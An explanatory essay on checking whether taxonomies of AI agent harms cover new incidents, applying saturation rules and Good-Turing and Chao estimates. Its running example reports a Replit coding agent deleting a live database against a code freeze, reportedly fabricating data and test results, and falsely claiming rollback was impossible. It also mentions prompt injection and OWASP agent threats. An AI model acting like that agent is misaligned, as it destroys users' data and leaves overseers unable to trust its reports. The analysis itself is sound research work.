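# Testing whether taxonomies of AI agent harms cover newly observed incidents

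## What it means for a new incident to fit a taxonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as calling software tools, running code or operating a screen. An agent with the right password can delete a database, whereas an ordinary chatbot can only give bad advice about one. As companies have started using agents, academics, incident databases and security organisations have built taxonomies of what goes wrong. A taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting harms, failures or threats, often with a few broad families divided into more specific types. People use the categories to count incidents, design tests and plan defences, so a harm without a category may go uncounted and untested. Testing whether a taxonomy is complete means checking whether its existing categories fit cases that its makers did not use to build it.

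Most of those cases are incidents, documented events in which an agent caused harm or failed in use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a similar definition, events involving agent use that directly or indirectly cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and finds that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also includes near misses. A demonstrated vulnerability is a separate kind of case. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. No one documented harm to a customer, so *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) marks the case as demonstrated and separates it from those with real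 victims.

The fullest evidence about an incident is the trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, actions and observations during one task, but outsiders rarely see it. Contributions to incident databases are voluntary and, as Ezell and colleagues point out, usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Anyone sorting public incidents therefore works largely from news stories and social media posts.

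To sort incidents consistently, researchers write a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for telling it from similar ones. Coding a case means assigning it to one or more categories under those rules. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of 12 types of failure between agents and people, and at one point split a category because its incidents differed in what the user could have done. In some, the user saw the trouble but had no time to stop it ("no timely intervention"). In others, the user tried to stop the agent and failed ("intervention or handoff failure"). A new case of either kind would have fit the taxonomy even before the split, but under a less informative label.

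### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the data, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

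Much of this account relies on Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The incident involved no attacker, and a coder has at least three things to classify: a deletion against instructions, invented data, and a false statement about recovery.

### Taxonomies of harm, failure and threat

A harm taxonomy sorts incidents by the damage done, a failure taxonomy by what went wrong, and a threat taxonomy by how an attacker gets in. The same incident can fit one kind of taxonomy well and another poorly.

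The Replit incident is easy to fit into a harm taxonomy. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists the harm types as "Economic/Property" and "Reputational". An agent that corrupted the same records through an arithmetic error could receive the same two labels. This is acceptable because harm categories are not meant to explain causes. However, the entry's machine-written explanation mistakenly refers to "permanent data loss", which Fortune's account of the recovery contradicts.

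Failure taxonomies differ in which breakdowns they cover. The one by Wang and colleagues covers breakdowns between an agent and the people who use or encounter it. MAST, a taxonomy from 2025, lists 14 failure modes for multi-agent systems, in which several agents built on language models work together on a task. These modes come from execution traces, not news reports, and Wang and colleagues describe MAST's subject as coordination among agents rather than with people. The Replit incident, as reported, involved one agent, one user and no published trace. A coder might still recognise a MAST failure mode in it, but the trouble arose between an agent and a person, which MAST was not designed to study.

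The security organisation OWASP released the OWASP Agentic Top 10 in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risk categories for applications built on agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10: agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Many of these describe an attacker's route, such as a hidden instruction that redirects the agent or a planted entry in its memory. The list is mainly about threats, but it also covers a failure that nobody provoked, since it gives Replit as its example of a rogue agent.

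Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports OWASP's argument for treating failures with and without an attacker together. The permissions that let the agent delete the database unprompted are the same ones an attacker would exploit through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent reads. The argument is persuasive for defences but less so for testing, because a test suite made up entirely of attacks would never trigger a failure that needs no attack.

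### Two codings of the same deletion

Wang and colleagues use the Replit deletion as an example of "insufficient control", their type for cases where users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent. They place it at high autonomy, where the agent makes decisions and acts on them while the user delegates, approves or watches. The deletion fits the type well because a constraint was in place and did not hold.

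But the label doesn't cover the invented data or the false statement about rollback. Coders in this study could give an incident several types, and "unclear provenance", for users who cannot tell what an agent generated from what it retrieved, probably covers the invented data. The false statement is harder to place. "No effective repair" requires that the user cannot undo the damage or get a remedy, but Lemkin recovered the data. "Limited visibility" concerns what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do, not what the user can still do about it. "Failure goes undetected" might apply if read broadly, since it covers errors that no one notices before they affect later actions. A coder who read it more narrowly would want to add a thirteenth type.

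Kumar and colleagues code the event, their record AIR-2025-0061, differently. They treat the data loss as real harm and call the agent semi-autonomous, because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but did so within a coding task that the user had delegated. Wang and colleagues label the same conduct "high autonomy". The two groups agree on the facts, but Wang and colleagues divide autonomy into two bands, while Kumar and colleagues use four levels.

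The registry also links its records to the OWASP categories and sets the minimum evidence each category requires. The Replit incident appears to meet the rule for rogue agents, which requires harmful or deceptive behaviour outside the agent's intended function or authorised scope. Tool misuse is less clear, because its rule requires the agent to have used a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its granted privileges. The Replit agent evidently had the technical ability to delete the database, but it had orders not to. Careful coders could disagree about whether an instruction typed to an agent limits its privileges, and therefore about whether the incident meets the rule for tool misuse.

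A designer can't tell from the labels "real harm" and "semi-autonomous" when Lemkin could have stepped in. Reversibility is also missing, because Kumar and colleagues found that public sources gave too little information to analyze it or financial loss. In the Replit case, the OECD's entry and the press account differ on reversibility.

### Five results for a new case

When a coder applies a finished taxonomy to a new incident, the incident may fit a specific category, as the deletion in the Replit case fits "insufficient control". Or it may fit only a catch-all, a category so broad that it accepts cases with little in common. The AI Incident Database entry for Replit carries a machine-assigned label from a general taxonomy of AI risks, "lack of capability or robustness", which seems to cover almost any malfunction. Catch-alls also take in more incidents as a taxonomy ages. Sidhu and colleagues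 observe that a taxonomy organised by technology and designed before the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

If no category fits an incident, the taxonomy needs a new one, and it matters whether that is a specific type within an existing family or a new top-level family. False statements about recovery would need only a new type, because Wang and colleagues already have a family for what happens after an error. A failure entirely among agents would need a new family, because all three of theirs concern dealings between agents and people. However, they rule such failures out of scope, so these never count as gaps. That decision is defensible given what they study, but it shows how much a coverage figure can depend on a scope rule set before counting began.

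Suppose 70 of 100 new cases fit a specific type, 15 fit only a catch-all within an existing family, 8 need a new specific type in an existing family, 2 need a new family, and 5 are out of scope.

| What counts as covered | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible cases that fit an existing family | 93 of 95 | 98% |
| Eligible cases that fit any existing type, catch-alls included | 85 of 95 | 89% |
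| Eligible cases that fit a specific type | 70 of 95 | 74% |
| All cases that fit a specific type, with out-of-scope cases as misses | 70 of 100 | 70% |

The new-category rate, the share of eligible new cases that no existing category fits, changes in the same way, from 2% for families to 11% for types. A claim of saturation, meaning that further cases yield few or no new categories, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level of the taxonomy and how catch-all categories were treated. Scope rules also affect coverage in real data. Kumar and colleagues found at least one OWASP category for each of 451 eligible records, which is full coverage, but they had excluded 36 others as out of scope. Counting those as misses would lower coverage to 93%.

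The table also doesn't show that studies usually count a case as covered once one category fits it. By that standard, the Replit case is covered once a coder has placed the deletion in a category, even if the false statement about rollback fits none. Counting each failure within a case separately would be stricter and would probably show lower coverage.

### Computer use and the Model Context Protocol

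New surfaces, the channels through which an agent acts or takes in content, can make existing categories harder to apply. For example, a computer-use agent operates software by viewing the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. This lets it use programs that have no special connection for AI, but also exposes it to whatever text is on the screen.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI models to external tools and data. A developer offers a tool through an MCP server, and compatible agents can then call it. But a hostile or compromised server can reach every agent that connects to it.

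An incident that involves a new interface is not always a new kind of failure. If the Replit agent had deleted the database by clicking through an administrator's web page, the category "insufficient control" would have fit just as well. Whether to add a category in such cases is partly a matter of judgement, and Microsoft has revised its taxonomy of agent failures.

### Completeness, reliability and usefulness

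A complete taxonomy can still be a poor one. A scheme with the single category "something went wrong" would cover every incident, and any two coders would agree on every case, but nobody could learn anything from the result. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can cover everything without overlapping or becoming too coarse to be informative.

Reliability is a matter of whether different coders, working separately, reach the same answer. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

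κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of cases where chance alone would produce 80% agreement, kappa is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team independently coded 139 incidents, and kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 types, with 0.85 for "insufficient control". These are good scores, but they don't measure completeness, because coders can agree perfectly that a case belongs under "other". Kumar and colleagues don't report kappa. Their second reviewer could see the first curator's labels while checking every record, so the review could catch mistakes but could not measure independent agreement.

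How useful a category is depends on the user's purpose. For people who run or search incident databases, a good category brings similar cases together. Editors at the AI Incident Database manually linked the Replit incident to a case from the same month in which Google's Gemini command-line tool reportedly deleted a user's files. The site's automatic text matching instead suggested other cases, including one in which a security robot drove into a fountain. A specific category for destructive actions taken against instructions would make links like the editors' routine.

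Test designers need a taxonomy to be complete because they tend to test for the harms it names. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases, and found that every case depends on an attacker's planted instruction. An agent could pass all of them and still cause harm without an attacker, as Replit's agent did.

Security teams have the most immediate need. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* site lists them among its intended users, along with standards bodies, regulators and insurers, and suggests consulting the registry when planning defences or checking during an incident whether the same thing has happened before. If a team plans only for listed threats, no one may be responsible for handling an unlisted failure. Fortune reported that after the deletion, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. This safeguard applies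 whether the agent has been attacked or has simply gone wrong.

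## Saturation as a stopping rule in qualitative research

Anyone building a taxonomy has to decide when they have read enough cases. Qualitative researchers have the same problem when deciding how many people to interview. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 214 interview studies from three health journals. Researchers who justified their sample size mostly cited practical constraints or saturation.

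Saturation comes from Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, whose 1967 book set out grounded theory, a way of building a theory from data while still collecting them. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) traces how the term's meaning has changed since. For Glaser and Strauss, a category was saturated when more data no longer helped the researcher develop its properties. They expected the researcher to seek out groups as different as possible before deciding that a category was saturated.

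That standard is demanding. Wang and colleagues classify the Replit deletion as "insufficient control". Suppose the tenth incident of this type involved a stop command that halted the agent but not the scripts it had already started. The incident would fit the existing category but reveal a new property of it, so Glaser and Strauss would keep collecting data.

Many later authors ask only whether new codes or themes are still appearing, which is an easier standard to meet. A code is a label for passages that express some idea, and a theme is usually broader, though many studies use the words interchangeably. In a study by Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi that Vasileiou and colleagues summarise, new issues stopped appearing after 9 interviews, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand the issues they had found.

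### Four models of saturation

Saunders and colleagues sort the definitions into four models.

| Model | When the researcher can stop |
|---|---|
| Theoretical saturation | More data no longer develop the properties of the categories in an emerging theory |
| Inductive thematic saturation | No new codes or themes appear in the analysis |
| A priori thematic saturation | The data adequately illustrate codes or themes chosen in advance |
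| Data saturation | New data repeat what earlier data expressed, often judged before any formal analysis |

A coverage test of a finished taxonomy measures something closer to inductive than to a priori thematic saturation. It resembles the a priori model in that the categories exist before coding of new cases begins, but under that model researchers check only whether the data illustrate the categories. Each of OWASP's ten categories could have plenty of examples while other incidents fit none of them, and a coverage test is meant to find those other incidents.

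In all four models, a researcher who stops collecting data is predicting what unseen data would show. Saunders and colleagues point out that researchers can check this prediction only by collecting more. They found several studies that claimed saturation and then added interviews to confirm it, which suggests that the researchers didn't fully trust the claim. Saunders and colleagues prefer to treat saturation as a matter of degree. Taxonomies of agent failures have an advantage here, because new incidents keep occurring after the makers stop collecting, and anyone can use them to check the prediction.

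### What the interview studies found

In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tried to find out when saturation happens in practice. They used 60 interviews, 30 from Ghana and 30 from Nigeria, with women at high risk of HIV about how people discuss and report sexual behaviour. Analysts coded the transcripts six at a time, starting with those from Ghana, and recorded every change to the codebook.

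| Interviews | New codes | Running total | Share of all 114 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (Ghana) | 80 | 80 | 70% |
| 7–12 (Ghana) | 20 | 100 | 88% |
| 13–30 (Ghana) | 9 | 109 | 96% |
| 31–42 (Nigeria) | 2 | 111 | 97% |
| 43–60 (Nigeria) | 3 | 114 | 100% |

The study is famous for finding 92% of themes by the twelfth interview. That figure is a share of the 109 codes from Ghana, but *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) later gave it as a share of all 114 codes.

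Interviews 37 to 42 produced no new codes, but each of the three remaining batches produced one, so a researcher who stopped after the first batch without new codes would have missed three. The loss would have been small, since only one of the five codes added for Nigeria was new in substance. Another was a kind of "other" category for rarely mentioned qualities of interviewers, much like the catch-alls in incident taxonomies.

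Counting new codes also misses changes to existing ones. The analysts changed the core definitions of ten codes, making seven of them broader. The code "religion" at first covered religious reasons for telling the truth. After the first Nigerian interviews, they widened it to include religion as a barrier to honesty, which added a new idea without adding a code. A taxonomy of agent failures could likewise look saturated if coders widened "insufficient control" each time an incident did not fit.

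Researchers who stop early mostly miss rare themes. Of the 36 codes that applied to the most interviews, 34 had appeared by the sixth interview. Of the 39 least common codes, only 62% had appeared by then, and 82% by the twelfth. Missing rare themes may not matter much in a study of what most interviewees think, but it matters more with agents, because a rare failure can also be very harmful.

More varied material tends to need more interviews. Hagaman and Wutich worked with 132 respondents at four sites in different cultures. Sixteen or fewer interviews were enough to find the common themes at any one site, but themes that crossed sites took 20 to 40 interviews per site, as Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024) clarify in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*. All the cross-site themes had appeared once at each site within 20 interviews, and it took up to 39 to see each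 of them three times. Contrary to the general pattern, the more varied samples within the study needed fewer interviews, a result that Wutich and colleagues want others to replicate.

Francis and colleagues turned saturation into an explicit rule in 2010. The researcher sets an initial sample size, say ten interviews, and then continues until a set number in a row, say three, add nothing new. Vasileiou and colleagues report that Francis and colleagues reached this point for all their constructs at the seventeenth interview. The constructs came from existing theory, so the study is closer to a taxonomy test than most interview research is.

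Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, re-examined five studies with 30 to 70 online interviews each. The first 15 to 23 interviews produced 90% of the codes, but the last new code appeared only after 91% to 100% of the interviews had been done. Many of the late codes applied to a single interview.

In four of the five studies, however, at least 73% of these late codes had been in the codebook since before the analysis began and had not yet been applied. Similarly, if insecure communication between agents first appeared in the ninetieth incident, OWASP's list would have passed a test, because it already has a category for this. Counting only the categories seen so far would wrongly suggest that the list was incomplete. In the fifth study, which mixed patients with two very different conditions, analysts had to add 69%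 of the late codes during the analysis.

### Base size, run length and threshold

Guest and colleagues proposed their 2020 method so that researchers could check saturation as they went along, using only simple arithmetic. The researcher makes three choices:

1. The base size is the number of cases to analyse first. The number of different themes in these cases becomes the denominator and does not change afterwards.
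2. The run length is the number of consecutive further cases in which to look for new themes. The number of new themes in the run is the numerator.
3. The new-information threshold is the highest ratio that counts as saturation. Guest and colleagues suggest 5% or zero.

new information = new themes in the run / themes in the base

If the ratio is above the threshold, the researcher analyzes another run. For example, a team building a taxonomy of agent failures might choose a base of 20 incidents, a run of five and a threshold of 5%.

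| Incidents | New categories | New information | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 (base) | 15 | – | Start the runs |
| 21–25 | 1 | 1/15 = 6.7% | Continue |
| 26–30 | 0 | 0/15 = 0% | Stop |

The team would report saturation at incident 25, confirmed by five more incidents. In the original method, the runs overlap, with each starting one case after the previous run started. If incident 23 brought the new category, the first run without a new one would be incidents 24 to 28, and the team could stop at incident 28 instead of 30.

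With only 15 categories in the base, the 5% threshold allows no new categories, because even one is more than 5% of the base. The base needs at least 20 categories to allow one new category. This rarely matters for interviews, where the worked example by Guest and colleagues has 37 themes after four interviews. But MAST has 14 failure modes, Wang and colleagues list 12 types, and OWASP has ten categories. The same 5% threshold would therefore be stricter for any of these than for a typical interview codebook.

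The ratio also differs from the new-category rate because it divides by categories rather than incidents. If one of incidents 21 to 25 needed the new category, the new-category rate for that run is 20%, while the new-information ratio is 6.7%. Someone who read "under 5% new information" as "under 5% of new incidents fail to fit" could badly overestimate a taxonomy's coverage.

Guest and colleagues tested the method on three sets of interviews by drawing 10,000 random samples from each and shuffling the order. With a run of two and a 5% threshold, the median stopping point was six interviews in two of the sets, by which point they would have found 78% or 79% of all codes. The third set, interviews with women in Kenya and South Africa, was more varied. The rule stopped after eight or nine of those interviews, with only 62% to 64% of the codes found. Lowering the threshold to zero raised this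 to 69%, after 12 interviews. Base sizes of four, five and six gave nearly the same results.

So a study can properly report saturation and still miss over a third of the codes that a longer study would find. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know what five more interviews would add without doing them, and they rely on earlier evidence that the most common themes appear first.

Their ratio does avoid a flaw in older studies, including the one from 2006, which divided the number of themes found so far by the total found by the end of the study. That figure must reach 100% by the last interview, however many themes remain undiscovered. It can also fall when later interviews add to the total. The first 12 interviews in Ghana had produced 92% of the codes, but the figure dropped to 88% once the Nigerian interviews added more. The invented incidents would score 15 out of 16, or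 94%, after the base and 100% by incident 25, even if incident 31 needed a seventeenth category.

With a fixed base, the result no longer gives the share of themes found. Estimating how many themes remain unseen requires a probability model. But the rule is simple enough for software to apply, and researchers have automated a similar one for coding agent trajectories.

### Objections from interpretive researchers

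Some qualitative researchers reject saturation as a stopping rule. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, argue that it treats themes as things already in the data. In their method, reflexive thematic analysis, themes are the researcher's interpretations, and codes can split, merge or disappear as the researcher's understanding grows. Another reading can always produce another insight, so it makes little sense to stop because nothing new is appearing.

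Critics also object to the methods of saturation studies. Thresholds such as three occurrences of a theme, or ten interviews plus three more, seem arbitrary to them. They suspect that themes saturate early because the codes are coarse. If researchers take their themes from the interview questions, the result is nearly circular, because every interviewee has answered those questions.

Wutich and colleagues reply that people misuse sample-size guidelines because the research behind them is incomplete, not because the idea is unsound. They want more studies of how the topic, the sample and the interviewing affect saturation. They also accept that saturation doesn't suit every purpose, and give no minimum sample for reflexive thematic analysis. Guest and colleagues (2020) concede that the threshold is subjective, but compare it to the conventional cut-offs for statistical significance, which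 are also a matter of choice. This is a fair defence of stating a threshold openly, but it doesn't show that 5% is the right one.

The disagreement about interpretation matters less for agent incidents than for interviews about people's lives. Braun and Clarke allow that saturation may make sense when the data are concrete, the collection is structured and the coders apply a codebook to fairly obvious content. Whether an agent deleted a database is a concrete fact. Deciding if the deletion shows "insufficient control" takes more judgement, but a codebook can guide coders.

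Their point about coarse codes is harder to dismiss, because a team could reach saturation within a few incidents by using catch-all codes such as "lack of capability or robustness". The test could also be circular. If an incident database asked reporters to pick from a list of harms, its records would tend to fit that list.

### Incident reports in place of interviews

An interviewer who gets a vague answer can ask another question. In the 2006 study, Guest and colleagues asked every woman the same questions in the same order, and their interviewers probed the important answers. A coder with a news story about an agent can look for other documents, but usually can't ask the agent's user what happened next.

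Saturation can make a taxonomy look complete too early. Wutich and colleagues warn that superficial interviews with little probing can saturate quickly, leading researchers to wrongly conclude that they have enough data. Public incident reports are often similarly superficial. If the reports omit the agent's chain of thought, for example, a category for faulty reasoning might never come up, however many reports a team reads. The team would need fuller evidence about each incident, such as the agent's trajectory.

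But the variety of incident reports tends to delay saturation. *Exploring the parameters of "it depends"*, from the health research organisation FHI 360, concludes that a study with a complex topic, a very mixed sample, no fixed questions and finely divided codes may never reach saturation. A collection of agent incidents has much in common with such a study. Its sources range from angry social media posts to technical write-ups, and its agents from coding assistants to customer-service bots. New categories could therefore stop appearing because the reports are thin, or keep appearing because the reports are so different, and the new-information ratio would not show the reason.

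Repetition is also less informative in incident reports than in interviews. Two interviewees usually raise the same theme separately, whereas ten articles about the Replit deletion may all rest on Jason Lemkin's posts. Duplicate reports have to be merged so that each incident counts once. Otherwise, a widely covered event could fill an entire run and trigger the stopping rule by itself.

The order of cases also means something different for agent incidents. Interview researchers worry that a chance ordering could affect when new themes appear, so some shuffle the transcripts and repeat the analysis. The method assumes that the questions and the kind of participant stay roughly the same throughout, but agent technology changes while the incidents accumulate. Shuffling incidents from 2024 and 2026 together would spread the newest kinds of failure across the whole sequence, hiding a late burst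 of new categories that date order would show.

Glaser and Strauss wanted researchers to seek out contrasting groups. A team coding incidents can do some of this by searching for reports in other languages or asking companies for internal records, but it can't collect incidents that nobody noticed or wrote down.

### Ending conditions for building a taxonomy

Information systems researchers have stopping rules designed for taxonomies. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and found that many had no clear method. In the method it proposes, the researcher first decides what the taxonomy is for and what conditions it must meet, then works in rounds until it meets them. Each round starts either from real objects, which the researcher groups by what they have in common,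 or from ideas about how such objects might differ, which the researcher checks against real ones.

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, such as timing, each with characteristics, such as synchronous and asynchronous. Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. An incident can belong to several of Wang and colleagues' 12 types, so each type would have to be a separate dimension, with the characteristics "yes" and "no".

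There are eight objective ending conditions. Three rule out duplicates among dimensions, characteristics and combinations of characteristics. The other five are:

- The researcher has examined all the objects or a representative sample.
- The last round added no dimensions or characteristics.
- The last round merged or split no dimensions or characteristics.
- The last round merged or split no objects.
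- Every characteristic has at least one object.

The rule against additions is much the same as saturation with a threshold of zero and a run of one round, but it sets no minimum size for a round. When Nickerson and colleagues tried their method on mobile applications, they classified three in the first round and five in the second. A round of three that added nothing would be weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete, so Guest and colleagues' run length is a useful addition.

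These conditions are stricter than saturation in other ways. After splitting a category, as Wang and colleagues did, a team would have to do another round, even if every incident already had a place. The saturation rules also don't require a representative sample. That condition is probably the hardest to meet for agents, since nobody has a full list of incidents to sample from.

Requiring an object for every characteristic resembles a priori thematic saturation. It keeps a descriptive taxonomy free of empty categories, but it would be a mistake for a threat taxonomy, because security teams may well want a category for an attack that researchers have demonstrated but no criminal has yet used.

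Nickerson and colleagues add five subjective conditions: a taxonomy should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. A robust taxonomy separates objects well enough to be interesting, which a scheme made of catch-alls would not do. A comprehensive one can classify every known object, or a random sample of them. An extendible one is easy to add to when new kinds of object appear. A taxonomy of agent failures could therefore meet all the conditions one year and need a new category the next, without any mistake by its makers.

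Researchers choose which of the objective conditions to apply, and Nickerson and colleagues used only two in their own demonstration. Readers need to know which ones were chosen but often can't find out. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 160 publications that built taxonomies, most of them using this method, and found that only 48% reported their ending conditions clearly.

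## Calculating how many future cases may need a new category

A team that follows a stopping rule knows when to stop reading cases, but not how many later cases its taxonomy will fail to fit. Estimating that number requires a probability model. Statisticians developed suitable models for counting animal species, and software testers have since used them to estimate what their tests have missed.

The quantity to estimate is the new-category rate:

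new-category rate = eligible new cases that no existing category fits / eligible new cases

The estimate depends on how the team counts. In the invented set of 100 new cases from the first section, for example, 70 fit a specific type, 15 fit only a catch-all, 8 need a new type, 2 need a new family and 5 are out of scope.

| How the team counts | Calculation | New-category rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coders must always pick an existing category | 0 of 95 | 0% |
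| Only cases that need a new family count | 2 of 95 | 2% |
| Cases that need a new type or family count | 10 of 95 | 11% |
| The same, but out-of-scope cases are eligible and count as non-matches | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Cases that need a new type or family count, and so do those that fit only a catch-all | 25 of 95 | 26% |

If the coding form lists only existing categories, coders have to assign one to every case, however badly it fits, and the share of cases needing a new category comes out as 0%. The form needs a "does not fit" option, and researchers who report a rate of zero should say whether their form had one.

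### Rules for adding a category

A team may not add a category for every case that doesn't fit its taxonomy. Suppose six of 100 new cases don't fit. In three of them, an agent wrongly told its user that lost data couldn't be recovered. In two, an agent kept working after the user had closed the account. The last is unlike any of the others. How many categories the team adds depends on its rule for adding them.

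| When the team adds a category | Categories added | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After any non-match | 3 | One badly reported case can create a category |
| After two non-matches in a row | Usually none | The result depends on the order of the cases |
| When three cases share a mechanism | 1 | A rare failure may wait years for a category |

If the six cases fall at random among the 100, there is a 27% chance that at least two are next to each other. A team that waits for two non-matches in a row before adding a category would therefore usually add none, and if it did add one, the two cases might have nothing in common. The rule is more useful as a warning, because non-matches are more likely to occur in a row when a new product has just started causing trouble.

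A shared mechanism is the best basis for a lasting category, but the team should give each odd case a provisional label straight away. Ecologists similarly use the term "morphospecies" for specimens that look different from known species but not different enough to count as a new one, according to *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper that applies ecological statistics to software testing.

The rate also depends on when the team adds categories. If it adds one after the first false statement about recovery, the next two such cases fit. The same happens with the closed accounts, so only three of the 100 cases count as non-matches. If the team waits to change the taxonomy until it has coded every case, all six count. Only the 6% rate measures how well the original taxonomy covered the new cases.

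### When every new case fits

Suppose instead that a team codes n new cases and all of them fit. The true new-category rate may still be above zero, because the team may have been lucky. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, each case has a 1 − p chance of fitting, so the chance that all of them fit is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

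p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% limit. If the true rate were any higher, n cases in a row would all fit less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n unless n is small.

| New cases, all of which fit | Upper limit on the new-category rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

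A taxonomy that fits all ten test cases could still miss a quarter of future cases. With 30 test cases, a single non-match raises the upper limit on that share from 9.5% to about 15%.

The upper limit is a cautious figure. For a best guess, Böhme mentions Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of a failure in the next case as 1/(n + 2) after n cases without one. For 30 cases, that is about 3%, or about a third of the upper limit.

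Neither formula accounts for how the cases are spread across the categories, so 30 cases of the same failure give the same limit as 30 cases spread over a dozen categories.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The spread matters because a team that keeps meeting categories for the first time probably has more to find. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to use this information while breaking German Enigma codes in the Second World War. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published the method and gave Turing much of the credit. Good imagined drawing animals at random from a population of many species, and showed that the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly:

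f₁ / n

Here n is the number of animals drawn so far, and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. For a taxonomy, incidents correspond to animals and categories to species.

This works because, if the cases are shuffled, each is equally likely to come last. The last case adds a new category only if no other case belongs to that category, which is true of f₁ of the n cases, so the chance is f₁/n. This is the chance for the last case rather than the next one, but the two hardly differ unless there are very few cases.

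The method doesn't need a separate test set, because it can use the cases from which a team built its taxonomy. But it estimates the chance that a future case will belong to a category not yet seen in the sample, and the taxonomy may already list that category. If a team coded 50 incidents under OWASP's ten categories and used only seven, the next "new" category could well be one of the other three. The estimate is therefore likely to overstate how often a taxonomy written in advance will need a new category.

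### Chao's estimate of the number of unseen categories

Good's paper mostly avoids estimating how many species remain unseen. The statistician Anne Chao proposed a way to do this in 1984, now known as Chao1. As *Improved nonparametric lower bound of species richness via a modified Good–Turing frequency* explains, Chao's method uses only the numbers of species seen once and twice. Common species reveal almost nothing about what is missing, because any reasonable sample would include them. If S is the number of categories seen so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice, the estimated total is:

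S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

If no category appears exactly twice, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 replaces the last fraction. Chao derived the result as a lower bound on the number of categories. It is a fair estimate of the total only if the unseen categories are about as rare as those seen once.

Suppose a team has sorted 50 incidents into 12 categories, with one category per incident. Four categories contain one incident each, two contain two each, and the other six contain the remaining 42.

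Chance that the next case needs a new category: 4/50 = 8%

Estimated total categories: 12 + (49/50) × 4² / (2 × 2) = 15.9, or about 16

The team is probably missing at least four categories, which together would account for about 8% of future cases. If it codes another 50 incidents without changing the taxonomy, it should expect about four that don't fit. If it adds categories as it goes, a formula Böhme gives for predicting discoveries suggests it would find two or three of the missing ones. Another 50 incidents would double the original sample, and ecologists usually avoid predicting further ahead than that.

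These estimates are sensitive to small changes in the counts. Good warned that the method works better when many species appear once, and here only four categories do. If the team decided that two of those four were the same, it would have 11 categories, with two seen once and three seen twice. The chance of a new category would drop from 8% to 4%, and the estimated total number of categories from 16 to 12. Such decisions are hard even for biologists. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomic experts who were asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time.

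The rule for adding categories can also distort the estimate. If a team creates a category only once three cases share a mechanism, none of its categories will contain just one or two cases, and the Good-Turing estimate will be zero however many odd cases the team has set aside. The team can avoid this by giving those cases provisional labels.

Estimates of the total number of categories can also vary widely with the method. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) examined 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of in some domain. In one set, 63 people named 143 fabrics. A model based on how quickly new items appeared gave a total of 210, while one based on the overlap between people's lists gave 753. For fruits, the first model gave 53, although the interviewees had already named 62. It is usually safer to estimate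 the chance that the next case will need a new category than the number of categories still missing.

### Cases with several codes

The original Good-Turing estimate assumes that every case belongs to one category, but a single incident can involve several failures, as Replit's did.

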